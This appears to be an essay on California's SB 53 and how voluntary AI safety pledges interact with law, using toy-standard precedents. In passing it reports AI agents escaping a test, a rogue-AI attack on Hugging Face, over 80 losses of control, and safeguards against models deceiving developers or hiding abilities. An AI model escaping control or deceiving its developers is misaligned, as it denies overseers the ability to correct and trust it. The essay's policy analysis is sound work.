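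Companies also missed their own deadlines. xAI published only a draft by February 2025, then missed its own three-month deadline for finishing it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without the safety report that should have accompanied it, and published one weeks later. The delay led 60 British politicians to accuse Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies tend to set commitments aside when they conflict with releasing a model.

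Under SB 53, a lapse of this kind can lead to a financial penalty. It isn't yet clear whether this makes companies more reliable, because neither scoring study covers the period since the law took effect.

### The dispute over OpenAI's wording

The first accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, although the company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, such a model could require safeguards against its own misbehaviour, such as deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities.

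The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said this model lacked that autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company also called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

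Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's answer. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI wrote the disputed passage in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, so it probably did not make the wording vague to escape that law. But the vagueness helped OpenAI once the law applied. In the earlier worked example, a vague promise benefits a firm only if the firm expects a lenient reading. OpenAI gave its own reading on the day of release, and under SB 53 only the attorney general could challenge that reading in court. His office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

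Three months later OpenAI published its separate legal framework. The dispute may have hastened this, since it had shown how awkward the older policy could be as a legal text. But OpenAI said it wanted to explain how its practices match the new laws, and Anthropic had separated its documents before any such accusation.

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released three models, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing the risk tiers described in the new framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no mention of the tiers in the models' safety reports. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company said it was confident it had complied.

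SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments that a developer carries out under its framework, and OpenAI's framework provides for tiers "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI could therefore argue that it did not have to publish tiers for these models. That argument would be awkward for loss of control, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test two months earlier.

### The lawsuit

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, if it causes what the law calls catastrophic harm, such as more than $1 billion in damage, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

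California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)) and sued the company in November. The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control, and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

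The court has not ruled on these claims. If it accepts them, developers will gain less than they may have hoped by keeping their boldest promises out of their compliance documents. The FTC used the same kind of argument against advertising companies more than a decade ago.

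## How a law can build on pledges without discouraging them

A law can discourage pledges because firms can no longer hope to prevent it, or because lawmakers base its requirements on what firms have promised. Lawmakers determined to legislate can do little about the first effect, but they can limit the second through how they use pledges.

| Legal design | How far a firm's own pledge decides its legal duties | Likely effect on pledges |
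|---|---|---|
| Minimum based on other evidence | Not at all | Firms can safely promise more than the minimum |
| Duty to follow one's own policy | Completely, until the firm revises it | Cautious promises, unless revision is easy |
| The same duty, with required content | Completely, above whatever the law requires | Firms must cover every subject but may promise little on each |
| Provisions that bind only if their authors agree | Only with the firm's consent | Little reason to hold back, but few binding promises |
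| Code that firms may decline if they have an equally good alternative | Slightly, if many people write the code | Firms sign what they can show they keep |
| Credit or legal protection for early movers | Depends on what earns the credit | More pledges, aimed at whatever earns it |
| Separate place for unenforced aims | Not at all, for the aims | Ambitious aims survive, but firms may move too much there |

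### A minimum that no single firm sets

In the worked example of the ratchet effect, a firm had no reason to hold back once lawmakers set the required level themselves. So a strict law doesn't have to discourage firms from promising more than it requires.

Companies often know more than lawmakers about what is feasible, so lawmakers are tempted to look at their pledges. This is a particular problem in frontier AI, where GovAI counts only 12 companies with frameworks. In the example, each firm's best pledge would be 5 if no law were possible. It would fall to about 4.3 if there were an even chance that lawmakers would base a four-period law on the average of all 12 firms' pledges, and to 3 for each of the three leading developers if lawmakers would use only those three. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by relying more on government tests, incident reports and outside research.

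### The 1978 advice to agencies

ACUS, the body that advises American agencies on procedure, suggested in 1978 that an agency should find out how many firms already follow a private standard, and why others don't, before adopting it. The agency should also find out whether products that met the standard have still injured people, whether inspectors could enforce it, and who voted against it. ACUS wanted agencies to look harder at standards that involve judgement than at those that only define terms or methods of measurement.

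If a standard deals with the hazard and most of the industry follows it, the agency could leave it voluntary, publish its reasons and check again periodically. If the standard is good but many firms ignore it, the agency should make it law. This approach gives an industry a reason to write a good standard and follow it, since doing so may spare it a regulation. It also gives careful firms some hope that the government will make careless competitors meet the same standard.

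ACUS confined this advice to standards from committees that seek consensus among different interests. It excluded codes that trade associations write by other procedures, and it would also have excluded a framework that one AI company writes for itself. But the distinction between measurement and judgement is still useful. A regulator could use a developer's method to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but decide for itself how much help is too much. Developers would then have less reason to keep good tests to themselves.

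### What happened to the toy standard

In August 2008 Congress turned a private toy standard into law. ASTM, the organisation behind the child-gate standard, had published the toy standard and still revises it. As with child gates, revisions become law automatically under *Mandatory toy safety standards* in the U.S. Code unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) finds that they don't improve safety. Congress also told the CPSC to examine particular hazards, such as magnets and batteries, and to write stricter rules where these would further reduce injuries. So if an ASTM committee leaves out an expensive requirement, the CPSC may still impose it on toymakers.

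ASTM has revised the standard five times since it became law, and each revision gave the industry an opportunity to weaken it. The Commission accepted most of the changes but refused one in 2009 and another in 2017.

The change the Commission refused in 2009 concerned toy chests. CPSC's *ASTM F15.22 Toy Subcommittee meeting* (2008), the record of a meeting a month after Congress acted, shows that the committee agreed to replace its section on toy chests with a reference to a separate ASTM standard. About 60 people attended, mostly from manufacturers, retailers and testing laboratories, and only one appears to have represented a consumer group. The plan may have been just tidying, since the record mentions no wish to escape the law. *ASTM F963-11 Proposed Revision* (Falvey, Chao and DiMatteo, 2012) reports that the Commission accepted the rest of that revision but kept the old toy-chest rules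 in force. The current standard covers toy chests again.

The 2017 change looks worse. ASTM added a sentence that in effect exempted push and pull toys, such as those that clack as a toddler walks, from a limit on continuous noise. CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2017) notes that the ASTM committee had not voted on the sentence and that CPSC staff had not seen it before publication. CPSC rejected it because it would have reduced safety.

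But toymakers may have had a reasonable complaint about the limit. In 2023 ASTM raised it for these toys from 85 decibels to 94. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024), the old limit was based on a child's ear being 25 centimetres from the toy, but a standing child's ear is about 63.5 centimetres away. The Commission concluded that the new limit protected children as well as the old one did.

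Other revisions made the standard stricter. The Commission's staff found that the 2011 version would increase safety. The 2023 version required more secure battery compartments and covered more toys made of materials that swell in water and can block a child's intestines. Two consumer groups, the Consumer Federation of America and Kids in Danger, asked the Commission to accept that version.

There is clearer evidence of attempts to loosen standards for infant products, which a similar law covers. In 2022 the Commission unanimously rejected a revised bassinet standard. *Joint Statement of Chair Hoehn-Saric and Commissioners Trumka and Boyle* (2022) explains that the revision would have let companies sell bassinets without legs, which parents can put on beds or countertops, where they might fall. The Commission had also rejected revisions to the toddler-bed standard in 2012 and 2015, both times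 because it found they did not improve safety.

The toy standard seems to have become stricter after it gained legal force, although the Commission had to block at least one change that would have weakened it. This is evidence against a strong ratchet effect, but nobody knows what the committee would have added if its revisions had stayed voluntary. The Commission has also had to fill gaps in the standard. In December 2025, after deaths involving inflatable neck floats, it wrote its own requirements for them because the private standard had no specific performance requirements for these products (CPSC's *Mandatory Toy Safety Standards* (2025)).

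A regulator also needs to be able to accept part of a revision. The Commission did this with the toy standard, but in November 2022 it rejected a whole revision on children's folding chairs because one change made the chairs less safe, even though another made them safer. Hoehn-Saric (2022) hoped in *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric* that ASTM would quickly resubmit only the good change, a test to keep children's heads from getting trapped.

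This process would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Toymakers share one standard, while each AI developer writes its own framework and may revise it several times a year. A regulator would need enough expert staff to notice one damaging sentence in any of these frameworks.

### Making developers follow their own policies

California's SB 53 avoids that work by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they write. Each developer's legal duty then depends on what it promised, which would normally be a strong reason to promise little. But the law also lets developers weaken their frameworks whenever they like, if they publish and justify the change. In the worked example, a firm certain to be bound by its pledge for four more periods would pledge only 1. If it could withdraw after one more period, it would pledge 2.5.

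Developers make more ambitious promises when they can easily revise them, but those promises are less useful to the public because a developer can drop one just when it becomes hard to keep. A legislature could require several months' notice before a developer weakens its framework. It could also let a regulator block changes that reduce safety, as the toy law does. Promises would last longer, but developers would probably write them more cautiously. Anthropic might not have promised in 2023 to pause training if it had needed permission to withdraw the promise.

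Requiring certain content prevents a developer from leaving out an awkward subject, though a company can still address a subject without promising much, as xAI did with its undemanding numbers. A long list of required subjects is also harder to cover for a newcomer with no safety staff. SB 53's revenue threshold spares most newcomers, but a small company might still train a dangerous model. A standard template would help such companies without excusing them from the work.

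### Agreement, alternatives and rewards

Australia let the banks' association veto enforceable provisions, and the banks' code ended up with none. An AI law with the same veto would probably have the same result unless developers got something in return for accepting enforceable provisions, such as fewer reports to file.

A code that firms may decline, like the EU's code for AI, has more advantages. ACUS recommended a similar arrangement in 1978, called a "regulatory guide", in which an agency would declare that following a private standard was one acceptable way to meet a general legal requirement. A newcomer could use the code as written, while a leading developer could use a better method of its own. If outside experts write the code, no developer has much influence over it, so none has much reason to promise less in its own policy. But someone has to judge whether an alternative is as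 good as the code, which is difficult when experts disagree about how to test a model.

Rewards can also offset a firm's fear of setting a high legal minimum. The firm in the worked example, facing an even chance of a four-period law, would go back to pledging 5 if each unit of stringency earned it a reward worth 10, twice what it gains in reputation. Rewards that large are expensive, and rewarding promises alone would encourage firms to make promises they did not intend to keep.

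California has begun to reward independent audits. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of government-approved auditors. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. This seems safer than full immunity, which would encourage developers to look for the easiest audit that qualified. The system still favours companies that can afford an audit.

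### Aims that nobody enforces

Australia's banks, OpenAI and Anthropic all separated their aspirations from their legal duties without being told to. A law could explicitly allow this by letting a developer mark some statements as aims and others as enforceable promises. The developer could then say it hopes to make a model almost impossible to steal, without risking a fine if it falls short.

The danger is that developers would label nearly everything an aim, just as committees that write workplace standards could escape enforcement by choosing "should" over "shall". Lawmakers can limit this by listing subjects on which a developer must make at least one enforceable promise. They should also keep the ban on misleading statements, so that a company may miss an aim but not lie about its progress. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could affect how freely developers publish aims, because if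 the court penalises broad assurances about safety, developers' lawyers will want fewer of them.

### Whether AI law should set minimum standards

SB 53 does not set a level of safety that developers must meet. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that a company could comply after announcing that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". SB 53 also would not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovered in a model already in use. ARI wants a federal law that sets minimum safety measures and gives the government emergency powers.

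The usual reply is that fixed rules would soon be out of date. A test that reveals dangerous abilities in one model may be of little use to regulators for the next, and developers might keep running it only because the law required it. A fixed definition can also easily miss something important. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, fell outside SB 53's definition of a reportable loss of control. SB 53 provides for a state agency to recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year. ARI accepts that rules can go out of date and points out that Congress can take years to amend a law, so it proposes letting a federal agency update the requirements.

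The worry that rules will become outdated is a good argument against writing particular tests or thresholds into a statute, but a much weaker one against general duties, such as a duty not to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. New York's legislature passed a rule of that kind before the governor negotiated its removal. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A code could supply the technical detail and change more often than the statute.

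SB 53 has no minimum partly because of concern about outdated rules, but *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry also weakened the law. The working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53 had warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification. In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies to submit recommendations on compulsory verification and emergency shutdown by that November.

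A general duty would still leave companies some reason to hold back. When a court decides what is reasonable, it may look at what leading developers do, so one company's ambitious policy could raise the standard for everyone. ARI's proposal has the same problem because it suggests that agencies could identify best practices from the industry's own commitments.

An agency could reduce this problem by fixing each minimum for a set period, such as a year, and announcing in advance what evidence it would use to set the next one. Developers could then exceed the minimum without immediately raising it. They might still become more cautious about exceeding it as the review approached, especially if they expected the agency to rely on their policies rather than on its own tests.
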